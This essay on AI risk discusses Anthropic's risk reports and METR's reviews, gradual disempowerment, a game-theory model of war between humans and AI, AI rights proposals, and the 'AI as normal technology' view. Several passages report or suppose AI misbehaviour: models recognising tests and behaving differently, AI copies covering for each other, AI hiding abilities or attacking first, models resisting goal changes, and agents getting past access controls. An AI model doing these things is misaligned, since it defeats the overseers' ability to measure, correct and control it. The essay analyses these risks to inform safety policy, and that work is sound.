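Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic still concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. A year earlier, Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated a comparable risk slightly lower, as "very low, but not fully negligible".

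In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR thought the August conclusion was probably right, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

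Limited capability is a poor long-term reason to feel safe. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much damage, the same safeguards may not be good enough for the next ones.

Outside reviewers have gained better access since then. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it can't veto what they publish about risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more confidential data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the mid-July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

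Rost gave the companies' voluntary commitments a failing grade for accountability because nobody outside the companies checked them. Outsiders now do some checking. As well as the reviews of Anthropic, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part. But METR can't order a company to change or withdraw a model.

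### Shareholders and managers

People often control others who know more than they do. Shareholders rarely understand a company as well as its managers, and ministers rarely know as much as their officials. Perhaps, then, people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves.

Shareholders need more than intelligence to do this. They can hire auditors, compare the company with its rivals, sue, and vote out the board. Managers want money and a good reputation, and they don't want to go to prison. A dishonest manager usually also needs other people to help or keep quiet. Even so, shareholders sometimes lose everything to fraud.

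Rost doubts that such supports would work for the most advanced AI. Shareholders with the relevant information could, in principle, understand what their managers had done, but people overseeing AI may not be able to understand what it had done even with that information. Non-experts can decide which experts to trust by looking at their past accuracy, their conflicts of interest, and whether other experts agree with them. Rost thinks a frontier AI has no equals against which people could judge it in this way.

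That seems too pessimistic at present. Several companies have models of similar capability, so people can use one company's model to check another's. These checks are less independent than checks by rival human experts, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. They are weaker still if copies of a single model do the work, keep the accounts and audit them, because the copies may be less likely than human colleagues to report each other's wrongdoing.

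There are also outside auditors, but they are few, and the companies choose what to show them. Past performance is less helpful with AI than with people. A manager may have a thirty-year record, while a new model has almost none, and much of that record comes from tests the model may have recognized as tests.

Punishment is the means of control that carries over least well from people to AI, since nobody can fine or imprison a model. But developers have more power over a model than shareholders have over a chief executive. They can test it in thousands of invented situations before giving it any responsibility, read a log of its reasoning, limit what it has access to, and retrain or replace it if they don't like the result. These powers are useful only if the tests and logs are informative and the developer can still manage without the model.

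Developers hold almost all these powers. A person whose bank or hospital relies on an AI system can't retrain it, read its logs or decide when to switch it off. For that person, the developer is more like the manager than the shareholder, and the usual ways of controlling a powerful company matter at least as much as ways of controlling its models.

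## Effects on social stability

The last premise of the asymmetry argument is about social stability as well as control. A stable society settles its conflicts without violence, and most of its people have enough say that they would rather keep its institutions than overthrow them. AI could undermine this stability in three main ways. People could lose influence because nobody needs their work. Power could shift so fast that the side losing it would rather fight than wait. And some people could use extremely capable tools against others. Of these dangers, only a war between humans and AI systems requires AI to have aims of its own, so the others remain even if AI is just a tool.

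### When nobody needs people's work

Companies and governments treat ordinary people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could gradually remove this need, until people had too little influence left to protect their interests. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or a sudden jump in capability.

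People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence them by taking part, because an economy that runs on human labour has to keep people alive, trained and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. People can buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. AI could break this link in several steps:

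1. Firms that use AI undercut those that don't, so reluctant employers have to follow or close.
2. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon. People become less competitive even before AI can do the work.
3. Employers can manage without their workers, who lose bargaining power.
4. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and people have less to spend.
5. Companies produce less for people and more for whoever has money, which may increasingly mean businesses that AI systems run.

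Suppose 1,000 dockers unload every ship in a port. If they strike, the port closes. Once machines unload 95% of the cargo and 50 dockers do the rest, a strike holds up only 5% of it. The dockers still have the right to strike, but striking no longer gives them much bargaining power.

People might get little warning from wages. In a simplified scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them.

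Governments could also come to need people less. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labour and military service. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often give them less say. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. An ideology that ruined every community that adopted it used to die out with its believers. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human believers.

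Attempts to repair one social system can weaken another. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then have money to spend, but they would depend on the government for it, and the government would no longer depend on taxing them. Companies could also use the profits from replacing workers to lobby against limits on AI, much as tobacco companies spent money for decades to influence policy. Weaker limits would bring larger profits and more lobbying.

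Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment from the more severe *absolute* kind. If people's total income doubled from 100 to 200 while the economy grew from 100 to 2,000, they would be richer, but their income would be only a tenth of the economy. This is relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people couldn't afford necessities.

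Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to be an agent. Workers could lose their bargaining power even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. The owners would gain, as defenders of the instrument view would expect. Kulveit and colleagues think a lot of power could also pass to the AI systems themselves, because these systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. This would require systems that make decisions on their own.

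### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, which may leave displaced workers without more complex jobs to move into. Machines have displaced workers for centuries, and people have always found other work, but those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left the more complex ones to people. The argument is about future AI, as current systems still lag behind people in judgement and in most physical work.

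Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could see the danger of losing power to AI and still fail to coordinate to prevent it. A company that holds back on AI may lose customers to its competitors, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. Someone who worries about AI may still use it for work or companionship. The researchers admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of power.

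People can have power without being needed, which also complicates the argument. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. Dependence on citizens therefore can't be the only thing that keeps a government responsive. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners live among working people who expect to draw pensions themselves, so neither example shows what would happen in a country where hardly anyone worked.

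Some of the later debate is about lost skills. According to *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, Subramanyam Sahoo argued in 2026 that people delegate to AI because they are less efficient than it is, lose their abilities as a result, and then become unable to resist further delegation. The post also treats lost skills as part of the cause, but places the start of the decline at a different point.

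The argument remains mostly theoretical, though Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to test it. Statisticians could measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and researchers could track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

### Jobs and elections so far

If gradual disempowerment has begun, the first signs should appear in the labour market. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and calls it mixed. Studies of the whole economy suggest that employment has been relatively stable, but those of the industries most exposed to AI find that companies are hiring fewer junior staff, while employment of senior staff has held steady or grown. In some firms, AI has raised the productivity of less experienced workers.

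Most of this evidence is from before companies used autonomous agents. An assistant that helps new employees write better may make them more valuable, but an agent that does the whole job may not. The drop in junior hiring fits the second step in Kulveit and colleagues' chain, since employers who don't hire juniors now will have fewer experienced staff later. But companies can cut junior hiring for other reasons, and the figures don't show that workers in general have lost bargaining power.

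AI was an issue for voters in the US midterm elections of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and utility bills that people blamed on data centres. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

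AI doesn't seem to have decided many votes, however. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, found that it mattered mainly in some local races and ballot measures. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favoured AI safety did well. According to the article, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

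These results are evidence against the idea that AI companies can already buy the policies they want. They are weaker evidence about the long run, because Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to lose its influence only after governments no longer need most people's work.

### Why a declining power may attack

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains how a rapid shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know that war is wasteful. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should always be a peaceful division that both prefer. One reason they may not reach it is a *commitment problem*, in which at least one side can't credibly promise to keep to the deal.

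Suppose two countries are in dispute over something worth 1 this year and 1 next year. A war costs each of them 0.1, and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining country would win with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.3 next year. If it fights now, it can expect

$0.7 \times 2 - 0.1 = 1.3$

The rising country can expect $0.3 \times 2 - 0.1 = 0.5$. Both would do better by sharing the prize peacefully, with 0.7 a year for the declining country and 0.3 for the rising one. Over two years they would get 1.4 and 0.6.

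Next year, the declining country could expect only $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ from a war. The rising country could then offer it 0.2 instead of the promised 0.7, and the declining country would have no reason to fight. Both countries can foresee this. Even if the rising country gives up the whole prize this year, peace is worth at most $1 + 0.2 = 1.2$ to the declining country, so it attacks now.

If the declining country's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, it could count on $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ next year. Peace could then be worth up to 1.4 to it, and the rising country could avoid a war by being generous this year. With these numbers, war is the better choice for the declining country only if its chance of winning will fall below 0.4.

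The limit of 1.2 applies if the rising country offers the least that the declining country will accept. If the two instead split what they save next year by not fighting, the declining country would get 0.3 that year, and peace could be worth exactly as much to it as war.

Making war more damaging deters it less than one might expect. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.2, fighting now would be worth 1.2 to the declining country, but peace would be worth at most 1.1, because the rising country could offer even less next year. The declining country would prefer peace only if war reduced its payoff by more than 0.4.

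In this model, neither side misunderstands the other or wants war for its own sake. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several other commitment problems.

Other political scientists think the danger of preventive war depends on secrecy. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. If a country could see its rival arming, it could threaten to attack before the new weapons were ready, so the rival wouldn't start. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about who is arming. AI may create a lot of this uncertainty, since companies keep their strongest models private and outsiders struggle to measure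 them.

The power gap could be between two countries, in which case AI could be a tool. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state might attack a rival that was about to develop superintelligent AI, fearing what the rival could make it accept afterwards.

### Humans and AI as the two sides

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to humans and AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, that can reason strategically, and that have roughly as much power as people do. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain. He argues that three common causes of war would be especially strong in a conflict between humans and AI systems of similar power.

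One possible source of conflict between humans and AI is the commitment problem. AI gets better with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may come to improve itself. Humanity would then be losing power relative to AI and might have good reason to attack while it still could. AI systems that understood this would have reason to hide their abilities or attack first.

Conflict can also start because the two sides disagree about who would win. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. As Fearon explains, Japan couldn't prove its strength without giving away how it planned to fight. Goldstein expects similar errors with AI because its abilities are hard to measure. A model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test would make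 the measurements even less reliable.

Goldstein also thinks a war between humans and AI would be harder to limit than a war between humans. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or to stop at a river because both sides have cities and territory. AI systems might have neither, so humans would have nothing similar to spare in return. He suggests measuring AI better, capping increases in its capability, giving AI systems some territory, and letting them take part in democratic politics.

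Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor, propose a legal remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). Current law treats AI systems as property. If a system shared only 40% of its owner's goals, the owner would benefit from replacing it with one that shared 80%. The system would have reason to resist, because it couldn't achieve its goals once it was gone. Salib and Goldstein call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would be better off at peace.

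Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, since people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue over harm, as companies can. People could then trade with them, for example by giving a system computing power in return for a cure for a disease.

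No court could enforce an agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because the destroyed side could not sue. But trade gives each side a reason to preserve the other. The invented payoffs below show how this works.

| One side's choice | Its payoff if the other keeps the peace | Its payoff if the other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Keep the peace and trade | 7 | 0 |
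| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Trade between humans and advanced AI makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Without trade, each side does better to attack, whatever the other does. With trade, each side does best to keep the peace if it expects the other to do the same, but it still does better to attack if it expects an attack.

Salib and Goldstein's argument that trade can keep the peace between humans and AI has to assume that each side would gain more from future trade than from destroying the other. Fearon points out that repeated dealings can't keep the peace between two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

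People might have something to sell even to AI systems that were better at everything. Suppose an AI system could inspect a building in one hour, while a person needs five. If the system could earn $1,000 in that hour by designing medicines, it would gain by paying a person $200 to do the inspection. But if it could run another copy of itself for $10 an hour, it wouldn't pay more than $10 for the inspection, which is $2 for each hour of the person's work. People might then still be able to trade with AI but not live on what they earned.

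Owning property could also speed up the shift in power that Goldstein fears, because a system that gets rich can buy more computers. Salib and Goldstein answer that, where these rights make any difference, they should on balance make conflict less likely. A system that owns property has something to lose, so courts could fine it. They concede that the rights would not solve every problem and that the most powerful systems might not need anything from people.

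*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems should own their weights and the computers they need to exist, with no possibility of losing them. It argues that even a superintelligent AI would then have rational grounds to stay loyal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that such rights need not make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system, because human rights often conflict and the law has ways of resolving those conflicts.

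When Goldstein posted a summary of his paper, *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, one reader doubted that humans and AI would each form a single party. Goldstein answers that his argument only requires one system, or several acting together, to have enough power to compete with states. Another reader objected that people might be as unable to negotiate with a dangerous AI as with a hurricane. If so, contracts and territory would be useless, and safety would depend on how people build the systems. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly concludes that the only sure way to avoid a confrontation is never to give the AI a motive for one, but warns that people may be unable to check whether a complex system has such a motive.

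A war between humans and AI systems requires systems with lasting aims that they would defend against people. A person could supply those aims by giving a capable agent a harmful long-term goal. An agent that only completes a short task, such as buying a cinema ticket, has nothing to bargain over. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models resisted attempts to change their goals, but they consider today's systems too weak for real strategic competition with people. Their proposal addresses what to do if AI systems become strong enough to compete.

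### Capable tools in human hands

Anthony Aguirre wants to keep AI a tool, but he doesn't think this would make it safe. *Keep the Future Human* compares a tool AI to a chainsaw, and an AI that is more than a tool to a pet tiger. Like a chainsaw, a tool AI would have no plans of its own, but it would matter a great deal who used it.

Access to AI is already unequal. Sharp and colleagues use the term *agentic inequality* for differences in power that arise because some people have more or better AI agents than others. They distinguish three sources:

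- *Availability* is whether someone can use an agent at all, which depends on price, language, skills and local law.
- *Quality* covers an agent's intelligence, speed and reliability, and the databases and software it can reach.
- *Quantity* is how many agents someone can run at once.

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's treatment. The patient appeals with the help of one free AI agent, which has only the refusal letter to work from. The insurer can run thousands of better agents with access to all its past cases, so it has an advantage even though both sides have access to AI.

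Sharp and colleagues call AI agents delegates rather than tools because they see two differences from earlier gaps in access to technology. Someone with many agents is more like an employer with a large staff than a person with a better tool, and agents can compete directly with other agents. But agents can produce this inequality just by carrying out tasks, even if they have no aims of their own.

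More agents don't always give a bigger advantage, because near-identical copies soon repeat each other's work. Several limited agents can sometimes outperform one better agent, especially if they use different models or tools. A person with a few well-chosen agents may therefore do nearly as well at some tasks as a company with hundreds.

A more extreme danger is that a small group could control AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma about such an AI. It may disempower humanity if it has the wrong goals. If it serves the people who control it, they have more power than anyone has ever had, and plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much. Making AI more obedient would reduce the danger from wrong goals but could increase the danger of misuse.

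Rulers have always needed other people to enforce their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can delay or leak a plan, and a mistreated army may stage a coup. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could remove these limits by taking over surveillance, policing and fighting. A ruler with obedient AI systems would need to keep far fewer people loyal.

The dilemma depends on one group having a monopoly or near-monopoly on advanced AI. Competition from rival companies and open-weight models makes it harder for one company to dominate the others. Competition gives less protection against a government, which could order several companies to cooperate and already has an army.

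A much smaller group could also do great damage. Salib and Goldstein note that terrorists who wanted to make a biological weapon have had to find experts who shared their cause. AI could make such experts unnecessary and the attack much cheaper. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

An attack like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, wouldn't require much agency from an AI. Stuxnet had no goals of its own, and its makers spent years planning the operation. AI could do much of the expert work in a similar attack while people chose the target and the timing.

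### People who no longer need each other

AI could also weaken society by giving people exactly what they want. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, an essay based on a speech, predicts that the most important effects will come from "superintelligent tools that serve human interests too well". The author calls this scenario speculative and thinks people who imagine advanced AI as a hostile alien species misunderstand the danger.

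People help each other partly because they expect to need help themselves. A parent who relies on the neighbours to mind a child has a reason to settle an argument with them about noise. If the parent got childcare, advice and company from machines instead, they might be better off, but they and the neighbours would have less reason to get along.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could take on the role of a friend. Most people can't get unlimited patience and affection from others, but AI can supply a version of both at any hour. It can also act as a teacher or therapist for many people who couldn't otherwise afford one.

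The same tools could bring people together. Sharp and colleagues suggest that AI could make it easier for people to find others with compatible interests and negotiate with them. Whether people need each other less will depend on what they use AI for, such as whether they use a chatbot to avoid a difficult conversation with a brother or to prepare for one.

### The case for wide access

If many of these dangers come from unequal power, giving more people capable AI might make society more stable. Sharp and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Agents could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and negotiate for ordinary customers. They could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who would otherwise give up. A small company could do work that once required a large staff, and a local campaign could draft a policy proposal without hiring experts.

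Access to AI may spread partly without government help. ChatGPT has spread quickly in low- and middle-income countries, partly because people can use it in ordinary language. The price of running models is also falling, and a cheap agent may be good enough for most everyday tasks even if richer people have a better one.

Sharp and colleagues also discuss a proposal called *universal basic agency*, under which everyone would have a right to an agent good enough to be useful. Some people could still have better agents, or more of them. A government could provide the agents itself or subsidize private ones. If it chose a single supplier, however, citizens and public services might come to depend on that company.

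Wide access to AI agents works best when one person's gain isn't another's loss. If everyone who qualifies for a benefit gets help claiming it, they can all be better off. In a lawsuit, equally good agents may give neither side an advantage and leave the court with far more paperwork, though that would still be fairer than only one side having an agent.

The main argument against wide access is that it would also give AI to people who want to do harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence could do more harm than good if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Resilience is most convincing where defenders can use the same tools as attackers, as when programmers use AI to find and fix security flaws before anyone exploits them. It is less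 convincing for an engineered virus, which could spread much faster than people could make and distribute a vaccine. Governments could therefore encourage wide access to most AI while restricting the few abilities that make mass killing easier.

Wide access to AI agents also does little to restore workers' bargaining power. An employer who can rent the same agent has no reason to pay an employee extra for having one. Workers would gain more from owning part of the companies that supply the agents, because that income wouldn't depend on anyone needing their work.

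## The case that AI is a normal technology

Resilience is one part of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay is the fullest statement of the instrument view. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this takes neither drastic laws nor scientific breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be a major one, and they also call electricity and the internet normal. They offer the phrase as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

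The argument has four main steps:

1. AI methods can improve quickly, but products take longer to build, and people and organizations take longer still to change how they work.
2. AI does good or harm mostly when people use it, so its largest effects will probably take decades, which leaves time to respond.
3. People became powerful through knowledge and tools more than through raw intelligence, so a very capable AI isn't automatically a powerful one.
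4. If people limit the power they give to AI, people using AI can stay ahead of AI acting alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They mainly reject the fourth premise of the asymmetry argument, that capability turns into power over people.

### Why adoption is slow

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish *invention*, such as a new kind of language model, from *innovation*, such as a code editor that uses one. *Adoption* is a person's or company's decision to use the product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread of its use, often along with changes to organizations and laws.

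Electricity shows how long diffusion can take. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity had hardly any visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who switched to electric power gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, gave workers more freedom, and changed how they hired and trained them.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-workers listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution makes sense. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already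 prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in the tests came partly from doctors who had already spotted the sepsis.

AI also learns slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and learning, but this took over two decades because companies had to make each round safe before attempting a larger one.

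In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor clarified in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In 2024 about 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

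These figures come from a time when people had to do nearly all the work of adoption themselves. Unlike an electric motor, an AI agent can help with its own adoption by reading a company's documents, replacing its old software and writing training material for its staff. Claude translated Bun in 11 days, the kind of job that companies put off for years. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including manage other AIs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organization's knowledge is not written down, but theahura answers that developers can pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings.

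Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so better AI can't remove them. Suppose a new medical product takes ten years: two to design it, three to reorganize the hospitals that will use it, and five for trials and approval. If AI makes the design and reorganization ten times as fast, the product still takes five and a half years. An online shop that needed the same five years of design and reorganization, but no trials or approval, would take six months.

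The argument that adoption will be slow is therefore strong for medicine and aviation, much weaker for software, and weakest for AI research. A new company that organizes itself around AI from the start also has no old habits to change. The outside limits can also change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ask how regulators could speed up drug testing so that patients benefit from AI sooner. That may be a good idea, but it would also reduce the time that slow adoption gives people to adapt.

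### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor think debates about superintelligence pay too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. This is close to what Bales calls power-to. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They see AI as one more tool of this kind, so they think it should be compared with a person who has AI, rather than with an unaided person.

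People can try to stop a more capable AI from gaining more power, or try to prevent a loss of control if it does. Researchers who expect superintelligence often doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put most of the effort into limiting its power.

"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that in chess a person with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves, but it argues that few real tasks are like chess. Most don't depend on very fast calculation, and in many of them chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already near that limit. If a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election, even a perfect forecaster who names that candidate will be wrong 40% of the time. The paper therefore predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained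 people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. It predicts the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

Results from Metaculus, a forecasting platform, challenge the first prediction but do not refute it. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. If human forecasters are close to the limit, the bots should improve little further relative to them.

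The prediction about persuasion has not been disproved either, but only because it is narrow. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed more minds than elite debaters did and raised more money for charity than professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, because people often give to charity willingly. To prove them wrong, an AI would have to talk people into something that harmed them. But someone who wants to win an election only has to change votes, which does the voters no immediate harm.

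The comparison between AI and people with AI is also less reassuring than it sounds. A person can always do at least as well as an AI alone by deferring to it, but a person who always defers only adds delay, which gives an employer a strong reason to remove them. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July 2026 keynote at a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan looked forward to a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI. That requires people to keep contributing something of their own, such as the judgement that the best models lacked in METR's tests.

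### Controls that don't need constant approval

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize two popular ways of controlling AI. Alignment, or training a model to have the right goals, leaves safety decisions to the model. Having a person approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so people either stop paying attention or lose business to less careful competitors. The testers of Claude Code who missed most of the dangerous commands behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

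The alternatives come mainly from engineering and computer security. The table applies them to an imaginary agent that pays a company's bills.

| Control | How it would work for the agent |
|---|---|
| Audit | Before the agent starts, and every few months afterwards, an accountant compares a sample of its payments with the contracts. |
| Monitoring | Software alerts a manager when the pattern of payments changes. |
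| Fail-safe | If the monitoring software breaks, all payments wait. |
| Circuit breaker | Payments stop when the day's total passes £50,000. |
| Least privilege | The agent can use one account and pay only approved suppliers. |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof establishes that the payment program can't pay the same invoice twice. |
| Reversible actions | Each payment waits for a day, during which staff can cancel it. |

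Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of setting up such controls and specifying exactly what AI should do, much as factory work changed from making things by hand to supervising machines.

People who see AI as a normal technology think alignment is especially weak against misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a shop from a criminal who wants the recipient's password. The better defences take effect after the email is sent, and include email filters, browsers that block fraudulent sites, and staff training. Likewise, they would try to prevent biological attacks by controlling access to dangerous materials and equipment.

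Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger of a catastrophically misaligned AI speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is above zero. They doubt it partly because organizations extend trust gradually. A robot that ran red lights or stole when told to fetch paperclips quickly would never get a more important job. They accept that a model might behave well until it had enough power and then stop, but they consider this an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on defences outside the model.

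Gradual trust works only if a system's behaviour in small matters predicts its behaviour in large ones. This is uncertain for a model that often considers whether it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 did. Defences outside the model have also failed. OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials and got past a government website's access controls. A limited permission protects people only if the agent can't find a way around it, and a more capable agent will probably find more ways. However, OpenAI's agents exploited ordinary security failures, which favours the instrument view.

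Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in their 2025 clarification that the case for slow adoption is largely separate from the case for easy control. But slow adoption would not help much if a system's own developers lost control of it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, argues that proper governance and technical progress on alignment are both urgent.

### When competition rewards removing limits

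An AI company that removes the controls on its systems may outcompete one that keeps them. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that companies have long competed by neglecting safety and that governments know how to stop them. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all neglected safety because the harm fell on other people. They stopped competing this way when regulation made them responsible for that harm.

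Markets can also encourage safety. Waymo was the most careful of the companies developing self-driving cars and became the leader in safety. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think carelessness contributed to both failures. But they also discuss social media, where companies competed to make their feeds more compelling and regulators were slow to respond. After a car crash, investigators can usually find out what went wrong, whereas researchers still disagree about what social media does to its users.

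Many uses of AI will resemble social media, in that no single event like a crash marks the harm. This is true when a hospital depends on one supplier, or when a town's young people can't find a first job. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, though countries have especially strong reasons to race to develop it.

Competition to build better AI is the hardest case for the view that AI is a normal technology. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both intend AI to soon do most of the work of developing its successors, while people read results and reports. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, expects companies to automate AI research end to end. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems that can build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. But a company that kept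 people involved in every step would fall behind.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main safeguards apply to AI products in use. Customers reject a product that fails, regulators inspect it, and courts award damages. These safeguards don't stop a company from using an unreliable system for its own research. Some harm has already happened before any customer used a product. For example, Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests.

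### Resilience or restriction

Governments could also try to limit who has powerful AI by licensing developers, controlling chip exports or banning open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this *nonproliferation* and oppose it. They argue that the technical knowledge is already widespread, and falling costs let more people use it. If everybody depends on a few models, a flaw in one affects all its users, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The few organizations that still had powerful AI would also have more power over everyone else.

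*Resilience* means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Some measures would be useful whatever AI becomes, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections, mandatory accident reporting, and help for defenders who want to use AI. Others, such as encouraging open-weight models and competition, would spread power more widely if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend these too, as long as governments stay ready to change course.

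However, changing course may be impossible, because once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can collect all the copies. A ban on publication is much easier to lift. But delaying publication also has a risk, because a company or state that gained a monopoly under a ban might be hard to dislodge.

### Markets, print and bureaucracies

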